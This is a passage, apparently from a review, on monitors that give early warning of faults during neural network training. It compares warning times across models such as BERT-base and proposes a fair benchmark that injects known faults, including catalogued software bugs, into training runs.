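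Warning times vary between models as well. *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (2026) tracked a collapse index at several layers of text encoders during fine-tuning. The early warning was strongest and steadiest for an encoder designed for the task, and weaker and more variable for BERT-base, a general-purpose encoder.

These monitors are hard to rank because each study chose its own models, faults and definition of success. For example, a 4,000-step lead over the loss in a run with an injected rounding fault can't be compared with a seven-epoch lead over accuracy in a healthy image classifier. A fair comparison would inject the same faults into known layers, leave some runs healthy, and record how many faults each monitor found, how early it found them, how often it raised false alarms and how much computing time it used. The software bugs that Wen and colleagues catalogued would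 be good faults to inject, because many of them left the loss falling as usual.
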